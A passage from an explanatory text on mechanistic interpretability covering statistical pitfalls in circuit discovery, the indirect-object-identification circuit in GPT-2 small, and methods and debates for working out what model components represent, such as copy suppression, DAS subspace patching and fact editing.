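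*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) argues that both goals are valid and gives each search method two scores. The first rewards finding parts that help the model, and the second rewards matching the full model, including the parts that hurt it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the second score can penalise a method for correctly finding negative nodes, because a small circuit that contains them performs badly.

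### Where to draw the line

Many researchers choose nodes by looking for strong colours in a heatmap. This works when a few nodes stand out, but two people may choose different cutoffs, and the colour scale can affect their choices. Zhang and Nanda adopted their rule of two standard deviations to avoid relying on visual inspection.

The rule is reproducible, but it always compares a head with the other heads. If 144 heads had no real effect and their measured effects were normally distributed noise, about 4.55% would still be more than two standard deviations from the mean. The rule would therefore flag an average of 144 × 0.0455 ≈ 6.6 heads.

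The rule can also miss real effects. Suppose one head has an effect of 1.0, five have 0.15 and the other 138 have none. The large effect raises the standard deviation to 0.087 and the cut-off to about 0.19, so the rule flags only one head. Without that head, the cut-off would be 0.06 and the other five would all exceed it. The rule also can't flag more than a quarter of the heads, because at most a quarter of any set of numbers can be two or more standard deviations from the mean.

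A fixed cut-off avoids these problems, but someone has to choose it. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the selection with many cut-offs and scores each edge by the share of settings that keep it. This shows which edges depend on one particular cut-off, though the researcher still chooses the range. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues evaluate each search method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that the comparison doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

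### Testing many nodes at once

The six or seven false alarms illustrate the multiple comparisons problem. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for one head chosen in advance. The same test flags about seven heads when applied to 144 that have no effect, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99.9%. Splitting nodes by position makes this worse. Noise alone would make the two-standard-deviation rule flag about 120 of the 2,652 nodes counted earlier for one short prompt.

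The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A head's p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the head has no effect. With 144 heads, it would have to be below 0.05/144 ≈ 0.00035, which corresponds to an effect about 3.6 standard errors from zero. The standard error measures how much a head's average effect would vary with new samples of prompts, whereas Zhang and Nanda used the spread across heads.

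The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It sorts $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05k/m$, and accepts the first $k$ results. This keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted results at or below 5%, under suitable assumptions about how the tests depend on each other.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied this correction to 18 ablation and patching tests across six models, and 14 remained significant. Two of the four that did not were on a model whose baseline score was at its maximum, so they provide little evidence about whether the nodes matter. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a study of a transformer trained on biological data, applied it to 95 tests, and 63 remained significant.

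With enough prompts, even a tiny effect can pass a strict significance test, so the researcher still needs a minimum effect size to decide which nodes are important.

An edge's average score can also hide changes in sign between samples of prompts. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* reports that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task scored positive in some of ten prompt samples and negative in others. The paper resamples the prompts and keeps only edges whose confidence interval lies on one side of a threshold. But its formula divides the spread by the square root of the number of resamples, so more resampling narrows the interval even without new prompts, which makes the filter less strict than its 95% label suggests.

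### Held-out prompts and controls

If a researcher picks the five heads with the largest measured effects, some probably rank so high partly because the choice of prompts happened to inflate their effects. Measuring them again on the same prompts repeats the exaggeration. Measuring them on held-out prompts, not used in the search, gives a fresh estimate. Any correction for multiple comparisons then has to cover only those five heads instead of all 144.

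Huang did this with 200 sequences of words, using half to choose five heads and half to test them. On the held-out half, ablating one of these heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412. For randomly chosen sets of five heads, the average was 0.029, and none of 1,000 such sets reached the selected set's average. Sets from the same layers averaged only slightly more, at 0.051. The ranking of all 144 heads was very similar in the two halves, with a correlation of 0.974.

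It was less clear that the heads mattered specifically for repeating sequences. Their effect on repeating sequences was 0.139 larger than on additions, but 7.8% of random sets had a difference at least as large. In a rerun with 500 examples, the difference fell to 0.056, and 27.4% of random sets had one at least as large. The heads clearly affect the output, but perhaps because they do something that many tasks require.

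*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses another control. The control patches random vectors into each head, ranks the heads by how well this works, and then patches the best ones all at once. This repeats the selection step, so it shows how good the top heads can look by chance. But random vectors may disrupt the model more than real activations do, so beating this control is only a minimum requirement.

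Testing on held-out prompts from the same templates can't determine whether a result extends to other sentences. The private test set in MIB is a little broader, since it uses names and objects that don't appear in the public prompts. Testing on new prompts also can't detect a mistake in the intervention code. Huang found one program that zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. None of its five top-ranked heads were among the top five from the corrected version.

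## A complete manual search: how GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to trace one behaviour through GPT-2 small, from output back to input. Their search combines most of the techniques described so far, and later researchers have rechecked several of its steps.

"Interpretability in the Wild" studies indirect object identification because the task occurs in natural English and has a simple solution: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In "After John and Mary went to the store ...", this leaves "Mary". The paper investigates whether the model does something similar, and which attention heads are responsible.

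### The prompts and the baseline

They generated prompts from the 15 templates described earlier, with the first two names in either order. They patched in activations from reference prompts with three unrelated random names ("Alice and Bob … Charlie"). These reference prompts contain neither the right answer nor a repeated name.

They measured every result by the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. This difference averages 3.56 in the intact model, which gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

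These figures compare only the two names. The right name had an average probability of 49%, which leaves room for other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) used a stricter test, which required the right name to be the model's most likely continuation. GPT-2 small passed on 79.7% of 300 prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 7.5% of the others. A prompt can fail this test even if the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", because a third word may score higher than both. The search by Wang and colleagues explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not why it predicts a name at all.

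### The heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues started the search at the last token, where the model produces its answer. For each head, they patched only the direct path from that head to the logits, using activations from the reference prompts. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally push the output towards the right name. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 normally do the opposite, since patching either one raised the logit difference.

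The choice of path patching mattered. Noising a whole head lets later heads make up for part of the loss, and head 9.9 ranked only twelfth when Vaidyanathan and colleagues used that method.

Patching showed that the three helpful heads matter, but not what they do. At the last token, they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, which suggested that they find a name and copy it. But attention shows only where a head reads, so Wang and colleagues ran two more tests.

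The first test measured how much a head attended to each name on 500 prompts, and took the dot product of the head's output with the direction in the residual stream that raises that name's logit. The more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

The second test used each head's weights. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that position. They then converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. A head's copy score is the share of names that passed. Over 1,000 samples, it was above 95% for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test doesn't depend on which name is the right answer, so it is evidence that the heads copy names in general. They called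 these heads Name Mover Heads.

The two opposing heads attend to names in the same way but lower those names' logits. With their output's sign reversed, their copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Mover Heads and speculated that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The later work on copy suppression in the previous section explains head 10.7 more fully.

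### What directs the Name Movers to "Mary"

A head that copies whatever name it attends to could just as well copy "John", so the next step was to find what makes the Name Movers attend to "Mary".

Earlier heads can influence a Name Mover through its queries, keys or values, but Wang and colleagues traced only the queries. The values seemed to contain just the names to copy. The correct name comes early in the sentence, before the repetition, so they expected its key to contain little information specific to the task. The query comes from the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.

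Wang and colleagues path-patched from every earlier head to the Name Movers' queries and found four heads that mattered: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four paths at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads must normally steer attention away from the subject of the sentence, so they were named S-Inhibition Heads.

Later work supports the importance of the S-Inhibition Heads. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts that repeated different names and so had different right answers. At the last token, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from the other prompt. A set passed if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. They tried all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The smallest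 set that passed consisted of three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. No single head or pair of heads among the model's 144 passed.

Experiments on the six datasets described in the section on writing prompts showed that these heads pass on both the name to avoid and its position, and that position matters more. Together, the two signals accounted for the whole average difference between how much the Name Movers attended to "Mary" and to the first "John". When both signals were wrong, the Name Movers attended to "John" and copied it.

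### What "position" means

Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name, though they said they had no complete answer. Their evidence was the earlier result that longer openings made no difference. But a longer opening changes neither that distance nor the order of the names, so the signal could equally depend on whether the repeated name came first or second.

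Later studies suggest that the signal carries the order of the names. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes the main part of the signal as reducing the Name Movers' attention to either the first name or the second. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, split the outputs of attention layers into sparse features and found that the signal depends on whether the repeated name comes after the word "and", not on the distance.

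In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. They found which earlier outputs cause a head to attend to a particular token by calculating how much its attention to that token would fall without them, which requires no patching. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names.

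In their example where the right name comes second, four heads mark that name with a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-Inhibition Head 8.6 writes the same signal at the last token. Name Mover 9.9 attends to the right name because the two signals match. When the right name comes first, this mark can't identify it, and 9.9 receives different signals that relate more broadly to repeated or parallel structure.

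The mark on the second name reaches head 9.9 through that head's keys, which Wang and colleagues had decided not to trace. They were right that a key can't encode which name will be repeated later, but it can encode whether a name came first or second. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive, not conclusive, but the split by name order doesn't depend on them.

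### How the model detects the repetition

From the last token, the S-Inhibition Heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average attention of 0.51. But their position signal is about the first "John", so some earlier head must have moved that information to the second one.

Wang and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads to the queries, keys and values of the S-Inhibition Heads. Patching the values had the largest effect, and patching the queries had no significant effect. Four heads had a clear effect through the values, and they fell into two groups based on their attention patterns.

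Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues called Duplicate Token Heads, attend from the second "John" back to the first. Like the induction heads described earlier, heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to the token just after the first "John", which is "and" in the example.

Wang and colleagues tested these roles outside the task by giving the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. At each token in the second half, a Duplicate Token Head should attend 100 positions back, to the earlier copy of the token. An Induction Head should attend 99 positions back, to the token after that copy, and raise that token's logit.

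On random tokens, heads 0.1 and 3.0 had two of the three highest scores for attending to a token's earlier copy. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five best at attending to the token after that copy, and among the 20 heads that most raised that token's logit. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so these scores can't depend on either.

Patching through the keys of the S-Inhibition Heads identified three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention was less regular. Wang and colleagues called 0.10 a "fuzzy" Duplicate Token Head and the other two "fuzzy" Induction Heads, and suggested that all three strengthen the position signal. Head 0.10 did not stand out in the random-token test. On ordinary web text it mostly attended to the current token, but when that token was a repeated name, it attended to an earlier copy. The evidence for its role is therefore weaker than the evidence for the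 roles of 0.1 and 3.0.

To find the token after the first "John", an Induction Head needs information at "and" that the previous word was "John". Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that supply this information by path-patching earlier heads to the Induction Heads' keys at that position. They found two Previous Token Heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which attended to the immediately preceding token more strongly than any other head on random sequences.

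To check that the position signal starts in the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, Wang and colleagues patched in those heads' outputs from sentences with the repeated name in the other position. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads in the same way. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect, so the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads pass on almost none of the token signal. The S-Inhibition Heads may get the name more directly, since they attend to the second "John" itself.

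### Checks that they skipped

Wang and colleagues list several checks of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads that they left out for lack of time. For the Duplicate Token Heads, they wanted to examine whether the query and key matrices detect identical tokens, and whether the value and output matrices copy information about position. For the Induction Heads, they wanted to confirm from the weights that the heads get their information from the Previous Token Heads and copy tokens as expected.

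The explanation of the Induction Heads is also incomplete. Normally, an induction head predicts that the text will continue as it did before, so after the second "John" it would favour "and". In this circuit, its output instead helps the S-Inhibition Heads determine which name to avoid. The random-token tests support the heads' usual role, and the patching tests show that they matter for this task, but neither explains how the same output can serve this second purpose, and Wang and colleagues didn't investigate it.

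### Removing all the Name Movers

The account now seemed to cover the whole route from the names to the answer, but most classes contained several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any. They removed all three Name Mover Heads at once by replacing their outputs with averages over the reference prompts. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though the model should have lost most of its preference for "Mary" if no other heads copied the answer.

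They then repeated the first step of the search with the Name Movers removed. Several heads that had contributed little to the logit difference in the intact model now contributed most of it. Among the Negative Name Movers, the direct effect of head 11.10 became less negative, and that of head 10.7 became positive.

The number of backup heads in the published circuit is partly a matter of choice. Wang and colleagues kept only heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a limit they call arbitrary. This left eight Backup Name Mover Heads. They report that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit performs.

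Wang and colleagues grouped the eight Backup Name Movers by what happened after the ablation, and the heads behave differently in the intact model. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend and copy much like ordinary Name Movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend about equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second.

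The word "backup" also suggests that these heads switch on when the Name Movers fail. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests this by gradually changing the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 from their normal values to their values when the two names are swapped. At each step, it measures the contributions of ten heads in layers 10 and 11. If a head switches on, its contribution should stay constant until the signal from 9.6 and 9.9 becomes too weak, and then increase.

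Seven of the ten heads instead changed roughly in proportion to the signal, even when it changed only slightly. All seven pushed more towards the right name as the signal weakened. This fits the view that they already oppose 9.6 and 9.9 in the intact model, and that ablation reduces this opposition. Head 10.7 responded about seven times as strongly as the next strongest. The seven even included 10.0, one of the three ordinary Name Movers.

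The result is less clear for the heads that look most like spare Name Movers. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no reliable response, although all ten heads passed the test under a different choice of reference values. The experiment also let head 10.0 respond, so it doesn't directly repeat the removal of all three Name Movers.

### The circuit in full

Including the backup heads, the circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues counted each head only at the positions where it matters, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The table follows the model's order of computation, roughly the reverse of the order in which they found the heads.

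| Class | Heads | Attention in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | From "and" to the first "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to "and" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the last token to the second "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the last token to "Mary", whose logit they raise |
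| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From the last token to "Mary", whose logit they lower |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | From the last token to various names |

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues kept these heads and ablated the others. The circuit retained 87% of the logit difference but failed their hardest tests of completeness. A later section covers these tests.

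### The missing MLPs

The table contains no MLPs because Wang and colleagues decided to study only attention heads. The task requires the model to move information between words, and only attention can do that. The researchers left all the MLPs running, including during path patching, so a connection between two heads in their circuit may pass through MLPs that the table doesn't show.

Removing one MLP at a time seemed to support this decision. The model still did the task well after losing any single MLP except the first, whose removal made it prefer the wrong name. But removing all the MLPs after the first at once reduced the logit difference to −1.1. Testing nodes one at a time had again missed an effect that several of them produce together.

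Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* lists follow-up questions, including suggestions from two authors. The questions include what role the MLPs play, what exact form the position signal takes, and when backup occurs. One suggestion concerns GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that reportedly does this task through a series of MLPs. A search restricted to attention heads would miss much of that computation.

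Wang and colleagues also took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version. A few heads again wrote directly to the output, but some of them didn't attend to either name, so the explanation for GPT-2 small may need to change for the larger model.

### Predicting when the model will fail

If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, it should do worse when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence about "Mary", such as "Mary had a good day", before John gives her the milk. As a control, they used the same templates but made the extra sentence about "John".

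| Subject of the added sentence | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Share of prompts where the wrong name scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| John | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Mary | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the explanation that adding a sentence, whatever its content, disrupts the model. Repeating "John" a third time even helped slightly, as expected if the account is correct.

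The prompts are simple, and Wang and colleagues say that someone could have found them without the circuit, given enough effort, so they are cautious about how much credit it deserves. They also didn't fully understand the errors. On these prompts, the S-Inhibition Heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This never happened during the search, because none of the search prompts repeated the right name.

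The model also did better than the simple three-step solution would. That solution discards every repeated name, which leaves no answer here, and a random choice between the two names would be wrong half the time. The model was wrong 23.4% of the time, so it must have some other way to distinguish them.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* with similar prompts, on which GPT-2 small preferred the right name about 89% of the time. They repeated the search by path patching and found the same 26 heads and only ten additional edges, which carry information about the second "Mary" through the Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads. With a third "Mary" in the prompt, they had to add another ten edges but no new heads.

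The attention patterns may explain why the model is still usually right. Head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", so it does little to help the model choose between them. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to the second "John", so they continue to steer the Name Movers away from it.

The original circuit did better than the full model on these prompts, with a logit difference of 2.72 compared with 2.12. Nainani and colleagues explain this as a side effect of the ablation. The circuit has a route to the Duplicate Token Heads from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary", because the original prompts contained "Mary" only once. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the information that "Mary" occurs twice, and the remaining heads detect only the repetition of "John", which is the wrong answer.

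They also found that the full model does better when the right name is the first name in the prompt. They traced this to Previous Token Head 2.2, which attends mainly to whichever name came first, while the other Previous Token Head, 4.11, treats both names alike. They left open how this preference affects which repeated name the model avoids.

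## Working out what a node represents

A patching effect shows that a node matters for the difference between two prompts, but not what the node computes. If restoring a head's output raises "Mary" above "John", the head might copy "Mary", direct a later head to the second name, or cancel a signal that favoured "John". Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that patching results don't show how the model behaves on other kinds of prompts, so a head that seems specialised for one task may do the same thing in many others.

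### Tools for examining a node

Attention patterns show only where a head gets its information. A token can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little, because its value vector may be short. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) therefore multiplies each attention weight by the length of that token's value vector.

Researchers use the logit lens to see what a node writes. They multiply the node's output by the matrix that normally turns the final residual stream into logits, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a head copies "Mary", then "Mary" gets a high score. But a node may also write signals that only later nodes use, and these need not correspond to any word.

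A researcher can also examine a head's weights without running any prompts. Multiplying its value and output matrices shows how attending to each token changes each logit. Multiplying its query and key matrices shows which tokens it attends to. Wang and colleagues' copy scores are a test of this kind. These calculations can cover the whole vocabulary, but they assume simple inputs, such as a position that holds information about only one token.

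The other two tools change the text. The first is the narrow contrast described earlier, which varies one property of the prompt at a time. The second is running the model on ordinary text to check whether the node still plays its proposed role outside the templates.

### How late MLPs favour later years

Hanna and colleagues used most of these tools to explain how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Path patching led them to MLPs 8 to 11 and seven attention heads. At the last token, the heads attend to the final digits of the start year. In the logit lens, their outputs give "32" the highest score in the vocabulary. The heads therefore seem to pass on the start year, and the MLPs seem to compare it with possible end years.

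The logit lens shows that MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years after the start year. MLP 11 raises only about the next 50, which limits the predicted length of the war. MLP 8 raises the score of the start year itself, with no sign of a comparison. Patching MLP 8's direct path to the output lowered performance by only 14%, but patching its paths through the other MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10, the figures were 56% and 16%. The logit lens is therefore a good guide to MLP 10 but misses most of what MLP 8 contributes.

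Hanna and colleagues then patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 separately. Patching most of them had almost no effect. No single neuron could compute greater-than, because each adds a fixed pattern to the logits and the prompt changes only the strength of that pattern. For example, a neuron that favours years above 30 can't switch to favouring years above 60. A group of neurons with different patterns can move the cut-off, and the ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of greater-than.

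They also found that the model's activations ordered the start years, but this ordering explained little of its performance. The years appeared in order when they plotted the inputs to the MLPs along the two directions in which those inputs varied most, and the outputs of the relevant heads were ordered too. Ablating these directions hardly changed performance. Even removing all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs only reduced the model's score from 81.7% to 64.7%.

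Other prompts helped to show what the circuit does. With everything outside the original circuit ablated, the model kept 98.8% of its performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on prompts about price ranges. It kept only 67.8% on a list of increasing years, but this rose to 90.3% when Hanna and colleagues added one MLP and two heads to the circuit.

The same circuit also operates when it shouldn't. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small predicts years after 1732. After "1732 is smaller than 17", where a later year would be right, the model predicts "32" and uses different heads and MLPs. "Computes greater-than" is therefore too broad a description. The circuit makes later numbers more likely when the prompt resembles a range. Hanna and colleagues couldn't determine whether it does this by comparing numbers or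 by looking up memorised lists.

### Head 10.7 on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues named head 10.7 a Negative Name Mover for what it did in one task. McDougall and colleagues identified its more general role as copy suppression, which means lowering the score of a word that the model is about to repeat. They did this by looking at web text on which ablating the head made the model's predictions worse.

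They sampled from the 5% of cases where the head had the largest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- A word from the text was among the model's ten likeliest predictions before the head acted.
- That word was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

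Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three criteria. In one, the text mentioned Adobe users who had picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords. The model favored repeating "Adobe" where the text continued with "passwords", and the head suppressed the repetition.

The weights support the same account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token lowers its own logit enough to place it among the ten most reduced. For 95.7%, predicting a token makes the head attend most strongly to an earlier copy of it. GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so McDougall and colleagues tested whether the head was just matching similar vectors. When they used input vectors on both sides, the match was much weaker.

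Finally, they turned the explanation into an ablation that removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicted most strongly at the current position. From each of those tokens, they kept only the part of the output that lowered the token's own logit. They then compared the result with ablating the head completely:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{partial}}}{D_{\text{full}}},$$

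where each $D$ is the average KL divergence from the unablated model's predictions. Limiting which tokens the head could use preserved 95.2% of its effect, limiting what it could write preserved 81.1%, and applying both limits preserved the 76.9% reported earlier. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, the figure was 88.1%.

This is much stronger evidence than a label based on one task. But almost a quarter of the head's effect is still unexplained, and the evidence doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act. McDougall and colleagues also do not establish why training produced such a head.

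### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

A label can also fail when a small detail of the prompt changes. Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, answers multiple-choice questions, where it has to find the right answer and then output its letter. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter (guessing would give 25%), but 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The larger model scored 68% with letters and 65% with text. Matching an answer to its letter therefore seems to be a separate skill from finding the answer.

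"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions with four options. It looked for nodes that directly raise the correct letter's logit relative to the other three. Out of more than 5,000 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. Some of the heads, which the paper calls Correct Letter heads, attend from the last token to the letter of the correct answer and raise its logit.

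The attention pattern also helps identify the earlier steps. Each letter comes before the text of its answer, and a token in a transformer only receives information from itself and earlier tokens, so the residual stream at "B" can't contain the text of answer B. The Correct Letter heads probably get the information about which answer is right from elsewhere. Patching suggested that one source is head 18 in layer 24, which attends to the text of the right answer and passes information to the last token. Most of its large effect on the output comes through the Correct Letter heads.

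Lieberum and colleagues then asked how the Correct Letter heads recognise the right letter. They could compress the relevant differences between queries and keys to three dimensions without reducing the heads' effect. The keys formed four groups, one for each letter, and the queries pointed towards the group for the right answer. This suggested that the heads look for "the Nth item in a list".

They tested it by changing one part of the prompt at a time:

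| Change to the prompt | Result with the three-dimensional version |
|---|---|
| Different separators between answers | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random letters, such as O, E, B and P | Recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | The heads seemed to contribute nothing |

Chinchilla did poorly with numbers, so the last result partly reflects a weakness of the whole model. With random letters, the queries and keys still pointed in similar directions but were closer to their averages. The heads seem to combine a general signal for position in a list with something specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe the heads, with names such as "correct item number" for the query, but warned that the names were only roughly right. They couldn't use the program to predict how the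 heads would respond to unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

### A direction that only seems to carry a variable

The Chinchilla study looked for meaning in a few directions within a head's activations. Researchers can patch a single direction by projecting the activations from both prompts onto it and swapping only that part. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, shows why the output can change as predicted even if the direction doesn't carry the variable.

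One example is a network that copies a number $x$. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output doesn't depend on unit 1. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so only unit 3 carries the number from input to output.

Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches in activations from a run where it is 5. For a direction $v$ of length one, the patched activation is

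$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h\big)\,v,$$

where $h = (1, 0, 1)$ and $h' = (5, 0, 5)$.

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches produce the expected 5. But in the last row, the patch creates a new route instead of finding the existing one. The difference between the prompts comes from unit 1, which has no effect on the output, and the patch transfers this difference to unit 2, which the network doesn't normally use. Patching either unit alone would do nothing.

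The paper looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" sentences. It used DAS to learn a single direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had switched places. It searched for this direction in the neurons of MLP 8, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant for the task, and separately in the residual stream after layer 8, where the signal about the names' order passes to the Name Movers.

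An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later. The paper removed the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions and patched again. For the direction learned in the residual stream, it removed the part that the Name Movers' queries don't use.

| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
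|---|---|---|
| MLP 8, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP 8, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the effect in MLP 8 depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the right answer. The paper even found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference, and the learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most changes which name the Name Movers attend to. The paper recommends checking more than the final output and searching in the residual stream, because everything passed on at that position has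 to go through it.

### Whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that the test can reject good explanations too. In the toy network, even the direction for unit 3 has a disconnected part, because some combined changes to units 2 and 3 cancel in the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

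That result depends on the vector's length. Rescaling it to length one, as in the original experiments, brings the output back to 5, so unit 3 no longer fails the test. But the misleading direction then passes too, because in such a small network its remaining part points the same way. The toy network therefore shows how a misleading patch can arise, but it is a poor test of the method for detecting one.

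The broader objection doesn't depend on this calculation. Natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction learned from them may include some of that variation without being wrong. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also acknowledges that rotating the toy network's hidden units would make the "illusory" direction look like the real one. It responds that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix MLPs with other parts of the model that seem to do different things.

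Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They consider a search to have failed if the direction it finds changes only 4.2% of answers. Percentage changes in the logit difference can be misleading, since lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would cut the difference by about 50%. The original paper had already argued that one node needn't change the answer alone, because several usually contribute to the same signal. Its experiments on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only have learned to return the other prompt's answer.

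Despite their dispute, both papers find the signal about the names' order in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither claims that MLP 8 normally supplies it.

The planted-pathway experiments described earlier showed that DAS can exploit hidden routes when they exist. In further tests on unmodified models, Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had found and the largest component of natural variation. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The real signal probably extends over several directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued. But in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on singular and plural verbs did rely heavily on neurons outside their normal range, so a learned direction needs separate checks in each model.

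### Where to edit a fact

Patching has also guided attempts to edit a model's factual knowledge. Meng and colleagues followed their causal tracing with an editing method called ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer. They chose the layer using average tracing results. It seems reasonable that the best place to edit a fact is where tracing locates it.

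Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLPs in windows of five layers and separately tried ROME at several layers. They measured success by

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the model becomes certain of it.

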